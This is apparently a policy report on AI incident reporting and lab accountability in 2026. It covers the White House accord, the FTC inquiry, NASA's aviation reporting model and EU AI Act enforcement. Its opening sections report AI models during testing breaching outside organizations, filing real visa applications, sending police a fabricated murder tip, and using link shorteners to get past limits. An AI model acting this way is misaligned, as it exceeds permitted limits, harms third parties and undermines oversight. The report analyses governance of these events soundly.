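Four of the six companies that signed safety commitments at the White House in late September had already admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached three organizations during security tests (Kelley, 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*). Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins (CNN, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

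Anthropic's cases came from an error in the test setup. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. No federal rule specified how thoroughly Anthropic had to search for such incidents. It found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of test sessions. That search missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and reported finding nothing else as serious.

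Late in September, Anthropic found some less serious cases. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorted them into four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

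*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a sensitive form, a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that the department had processed none of them and that its systems were never compromised.

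Another model, whose test involved visiting randomly chosen websites, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A duty to report immediately would have shortened only the delay after detection, unless it came with a duty to monitor.

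### An accord without an enforcer

The commitments of September 29 are called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord is one page long and calls for four layers of controls and auditing, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists:

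1. controls on the models;
2. internal monitoring;
3. independent audits;
4. board oversight.

The text sets no penalty and gives nobody the job of enforcing it, though it vaguely mentions future laws or regulations. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start," while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

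The four layers are sensible, and the third may be the most useful. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing records for an outside evaluator. Internal monitoring is less useful if managers ignore the results. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent auditor might have pressed the warnings harder, but a single page leaves little room to settle who picks the auditors, who reads their findings, or what happens when a lab disagrees.

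### "Not optional"

In early October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memorandum calling the company a risk.

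On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, and the next day it briefed the task force. The task force's leaders responded the same day with a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The leaders wrote that all AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models," repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards. They called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation," and said they would not tolerate delay.

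They did not cite a law. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement also left enforcement and penalties unclear. Several sources of authority are possible, but none fits well.

The leaders mentioned the accord, which they called a memorandum of understanding, and wrote that companies should "honor their obligations." But the accord is voluntary and only six companies signed it, while the statement covers every AI company, including those that made no promises.

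Executive Order 14409 does not help either, because it sets up only a voluntary review before release. Trump could try to revive Biden's reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, but the task force did not invoke the act.

Congress has passed one law that comes fairly close to an incident-reporting requirement for AI labs. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for organizations in critical sectors to report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. The duty depends on a rule that CISA has to write. Congress also designed the law for victims of cyberattacks, so it would more naturally apply to a company that a model broke into than to the lab testing the model.

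If a lab had asked its lawyer in October whether federal law required a report to the task force, the lawyer would probably have said no but advised reporting anyway. A few states have their own reporting deadlines and, more importantly, the Commerce Department had shown in June what could happen to a lab that officials thought was not taking them seriously. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. In this report's terms, it is a request backed by informal pressure, although it was worded as an order.

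Anthropic, the first company to report, was publicly rebuked on the day it disclosed its incidents. The task force described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, and it is unclear whose intent would count when a model being tested fills in the wrong form. The task force's leaders had a reasonable complaint about timing, since Anthropic found the cases in late September and told them on October 9. Still, the same-day rebuke may make other labs less willing to report embarrassing incidents.

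The leaders also told Anthropic that they expected full transparency to the affected organizations and to the public. Anthropic's report left out the organizations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because the organizations had asked it to. A lab cannot be fully transparent to the public while keeping those names private, and the leaders' statement did not explain which should come first.

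### The 120 days from October 15

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends on February 12, 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers to report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg.

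The leaders also divided up the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Michael is to build the system labs will use to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government.

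Michael's office has people who understand military uses of AI, but his part in the dispute with Anthropic makes him an unfortunate choice for this job. If the Pentagon ever had to justify a new designation, a frank report that Claude had ignored its instructions is close to what it would want to cite. No public evidence suggests that Michael plans to use reports that way, but the October statement doesn't prevent it, and Anthropic's lawyers should consider the possibility.

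The most detailed document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting. NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for labs that train or test AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The practices run from preparing for an incident to reporting it, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

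The agencies' definitions are more useful than anything in the task force's statement. A *control incident* happens when an agent takes significant actions without instruction that get past the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight, even if nobody outside the lab is affected. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an outsider tricks the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

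The visa applications fit the definition well. The model had a practice form, nobody told it to use the real one, and it went beyond the limits its operator had set. The Philadelphia tip is less clear, because the test involved interacting with websites. But the agencies include implicit limits, and any sensible operator would assume that a model should not invent evidence about a murder. The jailbreak that led to the June export order would fall outside the definition, because the researchers were deliberately steering the model, but Michael's system is also supposed to cover jailbreaks. Labs may therefore have to work with two overlapping categories.

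The agencies have not been entirely consistent about what counts as a control incident. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A lab that relied on the press release would conclude that an agent caught inside the lab's own network is not an incident, but under the document it is one. The agencies also left severity scores for future work and advise each lab to set its own for now, so two labs could rate the same event differently, much as Anthropic and the government did with the jailbreak in June.

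According to Hoefer, the agencies ask labs to preserve records, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and write a report afterwards. He argues that a collection of such reports could show which safeguards fail repeatedly and which frightening events rarely lead to harm. But a candid report is also evidence of what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want.

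Press reports in November described a move to limit liability for labs that report. How much that would help depends on who grants the limit. The task force could presumably get federal agencies to promise not to use a report against the lab that filed it, but it cannot bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. Congress could do both, and it did something similar in the 2022 cyber reporting act. Under that act, a report to CISA cannot serve as evidence in court, and governments generally may not take enforcement action against a company using information they got only from its report. The company remains liable for the underlying event if someone proves it with other evidence.

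### The FTC's investigation

Self-incrimination is a real risk for the labs, because one of the task force's leaders also runs the FTC, which is investigating the same companies. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The European Commission has been asking about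 the same incidents.

The FTC has long had broad power under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

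Deception seems to be the easier theory for the FTC, because labs have made many public statements about how safe their models are. The agency has long brought cases against companies that broke the promises in their privacy policies. It could try the same with safety promises, which might make the accord enforceable. If a lab tells the public that independent auditors check its models and no auditor ever does, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. It would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which might be hard for a page of general commitments. I think the FTC is more likely to target a lab's specific claims about its own safeguards.

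Unfairness would be harder to prove. The State Department and the Philadelphia police are not consumers of Claude, and Anthropic says the impact was minimal. The FTC would have a stronger case if a model exposed a company's private customer data.

The FTC's process is also more formal than anything the labs faced in June. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a subpoena, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce one. A company can also appeal an FTC ruling against it to a federal court. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so the more immediate risk for a lab is an order that places it under supervision, often for 20 years. If the lab breaks the order, the FTC can then seek penalties.

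Ferguson's two roles still create a problem, because as a leader of the task force he tells labs to disclose incidents immediately, and as chair of the FTC he can investigate what they disclose. The FTC's inquiry began before the task force existed, so it was not set up to catch labs that responded to the October statement. Regulators also have good reason to keep their powers when a company confesses, since otherwise a careless lab could escape responsibility for anything by reporting it first. But a company needs to know the consequences of confessing in advance, and no public rule establishes whether FTC investigators can see what a lab reports to the task force.

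### What a report might cost

An example with invented figures shows why this uncertainty matters. Suppose a lab discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. If it stays silent, there is a 30 percent chance that officials find out and impose a $50 million penalty.

| Choice | Possible outcomes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the incident | 30% chance of a $50 million penalty | $15 million |
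| Report it under a published rule that caps the penalty at $1 million | Between nothing and $1 million | At most $1 million |
| Report it and let officials decide afterwards | Even chance of nothing or $40 million | $20 million |

With the cap, a lab saves at least $14 million on average by reporting an incident. Without it, reporting costs the lab $5 million more than staying silent, even though officials might be lenient and the worst penalty for reporting is smaller than the penalty for hiding the incident.

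More generally, a lab that cares only about average cost will report when

*r* < *p* × *F*,

where *r* is the average cost of reporting, *p* the chance that officials discover a hidden incident, and *F* the penalty if they do. With a $1 million cap, reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is above 2 percent. With the $20 million average, that chance has to be above 40 percent. Officials could therefore encourage reports by getting better at discovering hidden incidents or by making the penalty for hiding them much larger. But a published cap is cheaper for the government, and labs can see it before they decide.

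The model leaves out several things that could change the result. A lab that hides an incident also risks losing its customers' trust and damaging its relationship with officials, and an employee may expose it. Those risks encourage reporting. Private lawsuits can discourage it, because a penalty cap doesn't limit what a court awards to a victim. The model also doesn't include the harm to people who might be hurt by the next incident if nobody learns from the first one, or any moral reasons a company might have to report.

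Labs' behavior is some evidence against such a cynical model. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found, even though its liability was not capped. Self-interest may partly explain this, because Anthropic markets itself as the safety-minded lab and was preparing to go public. Nobody can count the incidents that labs have kept to themselves, so the disclosed ones are weak evidence of how often labs stay silent.

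The example assumes that the lab already knows about the incident. I think its most important omission is that, in practice, a lab first decides how carefully to look. If reporting can lead to heavy penalties, the easiest response is to search fewer records, which is harder to prove and easier to excuse than a cover-up. Capping penalties for what a lab finds and reports would encourage searching, but if the cap also covered the harm, labs might spend less on preventing incidents. It is probably better to reduce the penalty for the violation a lab reports while leaving the lab responsible for repairing the damage.

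### How pilots report their mistakes to NASA

American aviation has dealt with the same conflict for fifty years. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

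The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program for reporting near-misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. So in 1976 the agency handed the reports to NASA, which had aviation experts but no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can file a report. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove details that could identify anyone and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date. The reporter keeps it as proof of filing, and the anonymous version can go into a public database. When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

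The FAA gives reporters two separate protections. The first is in section 91.25 of its regulations, which forbids it to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The second, which the FAA explains in an advisory circular numbered 00-46, applies when it learns of a violation from another source, such as radar. It may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if four conditions hold:

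- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

These limits address much of the objection that immunity excuses bad behavior. A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose or repeatedly makes mistakes gets no protection. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it on with the reporter's name attached. The promise of immunity binds only the FAA, so an employer or an injured passenger can still act on what they learn from other sources.

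NASA has received roughly two million reports through the system since 1976 and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Many pilots file partly to protect themselves, so the number of reports shows that the incentive works, but not how many crashes the system has prevented. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot measure how often something happens, because people choose what to report.

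Copying this for AI would be difficult. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier labs, so people in the field could often guess which lab an anonymous report came from. The FAA's immunity also protects individuals, while the question in an AI incident is usually what a company did. NASA's system works best for near-misses, and aviation has a separate process for accidents, in which the operator must notify federal investigators immediately. Several of the 2026 break-ins look more like accidents, because the models entered other people's systems.

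That division between accidents and near-misses might be the most useful part to copy. Labs could be required to report actual intrusions by name and by a deadline, and to report near-misses confidentially to someone who cannot punish them. According to Hoefer, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, have recommended extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. The October practices cover near-misses but do not settle who should receive confidential reports of them. Michael would be a poor choice for the reasons above. CAISI is a better one because it has no enforcement power and its staff already test the models, but it sits in the department that issued the June export order. Labs would probably want a written promise that others in the department could not see the reports.

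### The reporting demand under the six tests

The demand fails on *authority* because the task force cited no law that lets it compel a private company to report. The FTC's inquiry, by contrast, relies on powers Congress gave the agency to investigate and to act against deceptive practices, although applying them to safety incidents at AI labs is fairly new.

The statement does somewhat better on *publication*. Its full text is public, unlike the August framework for reviewing new models, and the agencies published their definitions a week later. But the leaders demanded disclosure before anyone had defined an incident, and the definitions are part of voluntary guidance. A lab still cannot tell how serious an event must be to require a report, how soon "immediately" means, or what would happen if it reported late.

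The leaders explained publicly why they were acting, which partly meets the standard of *hearing and reasons*. Anthropic had briefed them before they issued the statement. But labs have no procedure for responding to a finding that they reported too late or fixed too little, whereas companies in the FTC's inquiry at least get a formal process.

Labs have a clearer idea than they did in June of whom to negotiate with, because they now know which official is designing the reporting system and who runs the working group on the accord. Neither the official nor the working group has published a record of what they have agreed with any lab.

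Labs cannot get an independent review of the October statement. A court would probably treat the statement as a request with no legal effect, so a lab would have little to challenge until officials punished it under some other power. If the FTC punished a lab, a federal court could review that decision.

On its face, the statement applies equally to every AI company, including those that did not sign the accord. Whether it will last is much less certain, because it depends on a task force that a president can dissolve and an accord that no court would enforce as written. The task force also has until February to decide what should replace both itself and the accord.

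## The European Union: published rules and a negotiated code of practice

The European Commission asked about the same break-ins in the autumn of 2026, but it could cite a statute. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to investigate them, and the Commission can fine them or order a model off the European market.

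### Which models the Act covers

The Act distinguishes AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, from general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and on which other companies build their systems. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk."

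The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's revoked reporting order. A lab can estimate this before training starts. The usual approximation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

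6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is almost four times the threshold. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. It can submit evidence that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. A lab can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months if there are new reasons.

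A small, well-trained model can be better at hacking than a large, poorly trained one, so the rules let labs rebut the classification of a large model and let officials designate a small one.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four more duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
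- to protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The AI Act relies on duties that officials can check and enforce. A lab that believes it has met them can release a model without permission.

### How a thousand participants wrote the code

These duties are very general. The Act does not specify, for example, whether evaluating a model should take a weekend or a year. It left the details to a code of practice, which the AI Office began organizing in 2024. Nearly a thousand participants from AI companies, universities, civil society groups and the creative industries joined. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and drafted the code. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments on each. The final version appeared on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's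 deadline.

Google and Meta criticized the drafts early in 2025, chiefly over outside testing and copyright, where they thought the code demanded more than the Act did. The drafters made some concessions. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research among the systemic risks. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Labs must still look for other risks, but they have more discretion over which ones to pursue. The drafters also dropped a commitment to seek information about how other companies had gathered the datasets they supplied to labs. The final code still requires outside testing, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a lab searches for qualified testers and finds none.

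Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the process was unbalanced because AI companies got dedicated workshops with the chairs while other participants had less access. There was a fair reason to consult the companies closely, since they would have to carry out the commitments, but close consultation is also how regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the companies regulated, usually starts. Unlike the talks in Washington, these talks left a public series of drafts, so critics could see which commitments had weakened.

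More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. The first list included no leading Chinese lab. Google signed but warned that the rules might slow AI development in Europe or expose trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later, Meta signed the White House accord, which is unenforceable.

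### What a lab gets for signing

A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties. In a note on Anthropic's Mythos model, GGI, an international network of law and accounting firms, explains that the Commission has confirmed the code is adequate for this. GGI adds that the guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access and vetted users, much like Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

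A lab that signs the code still has to carry out its commitments, and a court could decide that the Act requires more. Only formal European technical standards, once they exist, create a legal presumption that a company following them complies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been arguing for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

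A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission has warned that it may send such companies more requests for information. When it sets a fine, it must take a signatory's commitments into account. The main benefit of signing is predictability, because a signatory knows in advance what officials will check, while Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade them that its own method is good enough.

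### A year of duties without enforcement

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines for another year, as Tech Policy Press explained. Officials intended the delay to give labs time to adjust, and promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

In that year the AI Office depended on requests, much as officials in Washington did, but had less leverage. It struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its latest model while officials pressed Anthropic for access to its own. When safety oversight depends on requests, a lab could use cooperation to compete with a rival.

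The powers that began on August 2, 2026, are much stronger. The table draws on the Act and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers from a lab | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
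| Evaluation | Test a model, or appoint outside experts to test it | It must need more information to judge compliance, or be investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measure | Require a lab to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a systemic risk needs a serious concern that an evaluation supports |
| Interim measure | Keep a model off the market before proceedings open | The matter must be urgent, and an infringement must appear likely at first sight |
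| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The lab must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must get a chance to reply |

The Commission can fine a lab for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for labs with a turnover above €500 million, so a lab with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million.

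When it evaluates a model, the Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the lab's employees have. It can also make the lab turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Labs may object to an outside expert who lacks independence, and the experts must keep what they learn confidential. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies.

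### Defending a case in Brussels

The Commission must send a lab its preliminary findings before fining it. The lab then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence. The draft procedure set a minimum of 14 days, according to PPC Land, so the consultation may have led to the extra week. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a frontier model behaves, though the Commission can allow more.

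The lab can get access to the Commission's file along with the findings. It receives every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A small group of outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's evidence without redactions, on condition that they don't share it with the lab. The Commission's internal papers remain confidential. This is more than Anthropic received in June, when officials had put nothing about the evidence in writing, but the lab gets it only after the Commission has formed a preliminary view.

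The interim measure is the closest European equivalent of that June order. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) objected that the Act allowed such measures only for AI systems, so the Commission could not create them for models in a procedural regulation. It also objected that the draft gave the lab no right to be heard first. The Commission kept the measure, and the article that creates it still does not mention a hearing. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them, so a lab would have a good argument that the Commission must at least hear it briefly. CCIA Europe's objection that the Commission lacks the authority to create the measure also looks serious, and a court may eventually have to decide it.

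A lab can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court within two months, then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But these courts are slow. The Commission fined Google in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service, and Google's last appeal ended in 2024. A lab whose model the Commission had withdrawn could not wait that long, so it would have to ask the court to suspend the decision in the meantime, which judges rarely do.

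### The first inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By July 31, two days before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission about their break-ins, according to Foo (2026) at Reuters. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained about the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog," according to The Next Web.

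The Commission soon made its first reported use of the new powers, asking selected developers, which it did not name, about security, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some providers received no request because officials were already in close dialogue with them. On October 9 she described the questions to the Scientific Panel, including whether labs ran their models in environments the models could not escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

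In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the inquiry. Both labs had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organizations.

As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

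The EU Charter forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the law provided when the offense happened, and European courts have applied similar protection to large administrative fines. The labs could therefore argue that a fine for the Hugging Face hack or Anthropic's first three breaches would be retroactive, because these all came before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission could reply that the duties were a year old by then, and that a lab which kept running tests with weak containment after August 2 was still breaching them.

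### Does the research exemption cover an escaped model?

The labs have a more basic defense in Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The provision is quoted in an analysis of the Act by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, considers the exemption very clear and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

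His reading fits the structure of the law. As the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Act is product legislation, and concepts such as placing on the market determine when it applies. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and an agent breaking into a stranger's server does not meet that definition. Another argument for the exemption is practical. Labs have to test whether a model can hack to learn whether it is safe to release, and they might test less if every test exposed them to a fine.

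The Commission has given two replies that are hard to reconcile. In September it told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply over the model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. In October an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

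The virus comparison is a sensible reason to have a rule about escapes, but it is weaker evidence that the Act contains one, because the exemption in Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that go wrong. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accident.

The Act's text better supports the argument about a model's whole life. A lab may have to notify the Commission during training, as soon as it knows that the model will cross the threshold, and it must evaluate the model before release. According to the legal research service Lexis+, a Commission question-and-answer paper also recognizes that some duties concern the development stage. These duties would make little sense if Article 2(8) removed everything before release from the Act. The most plausible compromise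 is that a developer who puts a model on the European market must answer for how it managed the risks during development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg something similar, that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

That would still leave a gap if a model escaped and caused damage, and its lab then deleted it without ever selling it. The lab would never have placed that model on the market, so it is hard to see which duty under the Act it would have breached. If the lab was instead testing a model already on sale in Europe, the exemption for research done before a model goes on the market would not help it much. Whether a company breached the Act may therefore depend on which of its models was involved in each incident, and only the Court of Justice can give a final ruling.

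### Published law can still be vague

This dispute supports a common criticism of the EU's approach, that a published law can still be unclear. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) finds that even the distinction between an AI system and an AI model is legally uncertain, because the Act's broad definitions do not match the terms researchers use.

Deciding which incidents to report is a more immediate problem for labs. OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office but did not report a May event involving RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*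 noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a lab has to report it, and that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that tries and fails to break into a software library has probably caused none of these, although the attempt is the kind of warning a safety regulator would want.

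The code of practice sets deadlines for a signatory's first report of a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Commission has also published a reporting form and said that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, filing gives a lab no immunity, and the office that receives the report can also investigate the lab.

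A general standard can still be good law. When legislators wrote the Act in 2024, they could not have listed every way an AI agent might misbehave, and a precise list would have encouraged labs to look for gaps. Officials can make a broad duty more precise with guidance, and courts can correct them. But this takes years, and the first labs to face enforcement bear the burden of settling what the duty means for later ones. The Commission could shorten the wait by publishing examples of escapes that do and do not require a report.

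### The law can also move

In July 2025, a group of large European companies that included Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause, but four months later it proposed one for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. The Council, which represents the member states, approved the resulting amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on June 29, 2026. The amendment moved the main deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It took effect on July 27, six days before many of the original duties would have started.

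A company that had spent two years preparing for August 2026 had reason to wish it had waited like its slower competitors. The episode also gives companies an incentive to lobby against a deadline instead of preparing for it. The amendment loosened parts of the law, but it also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

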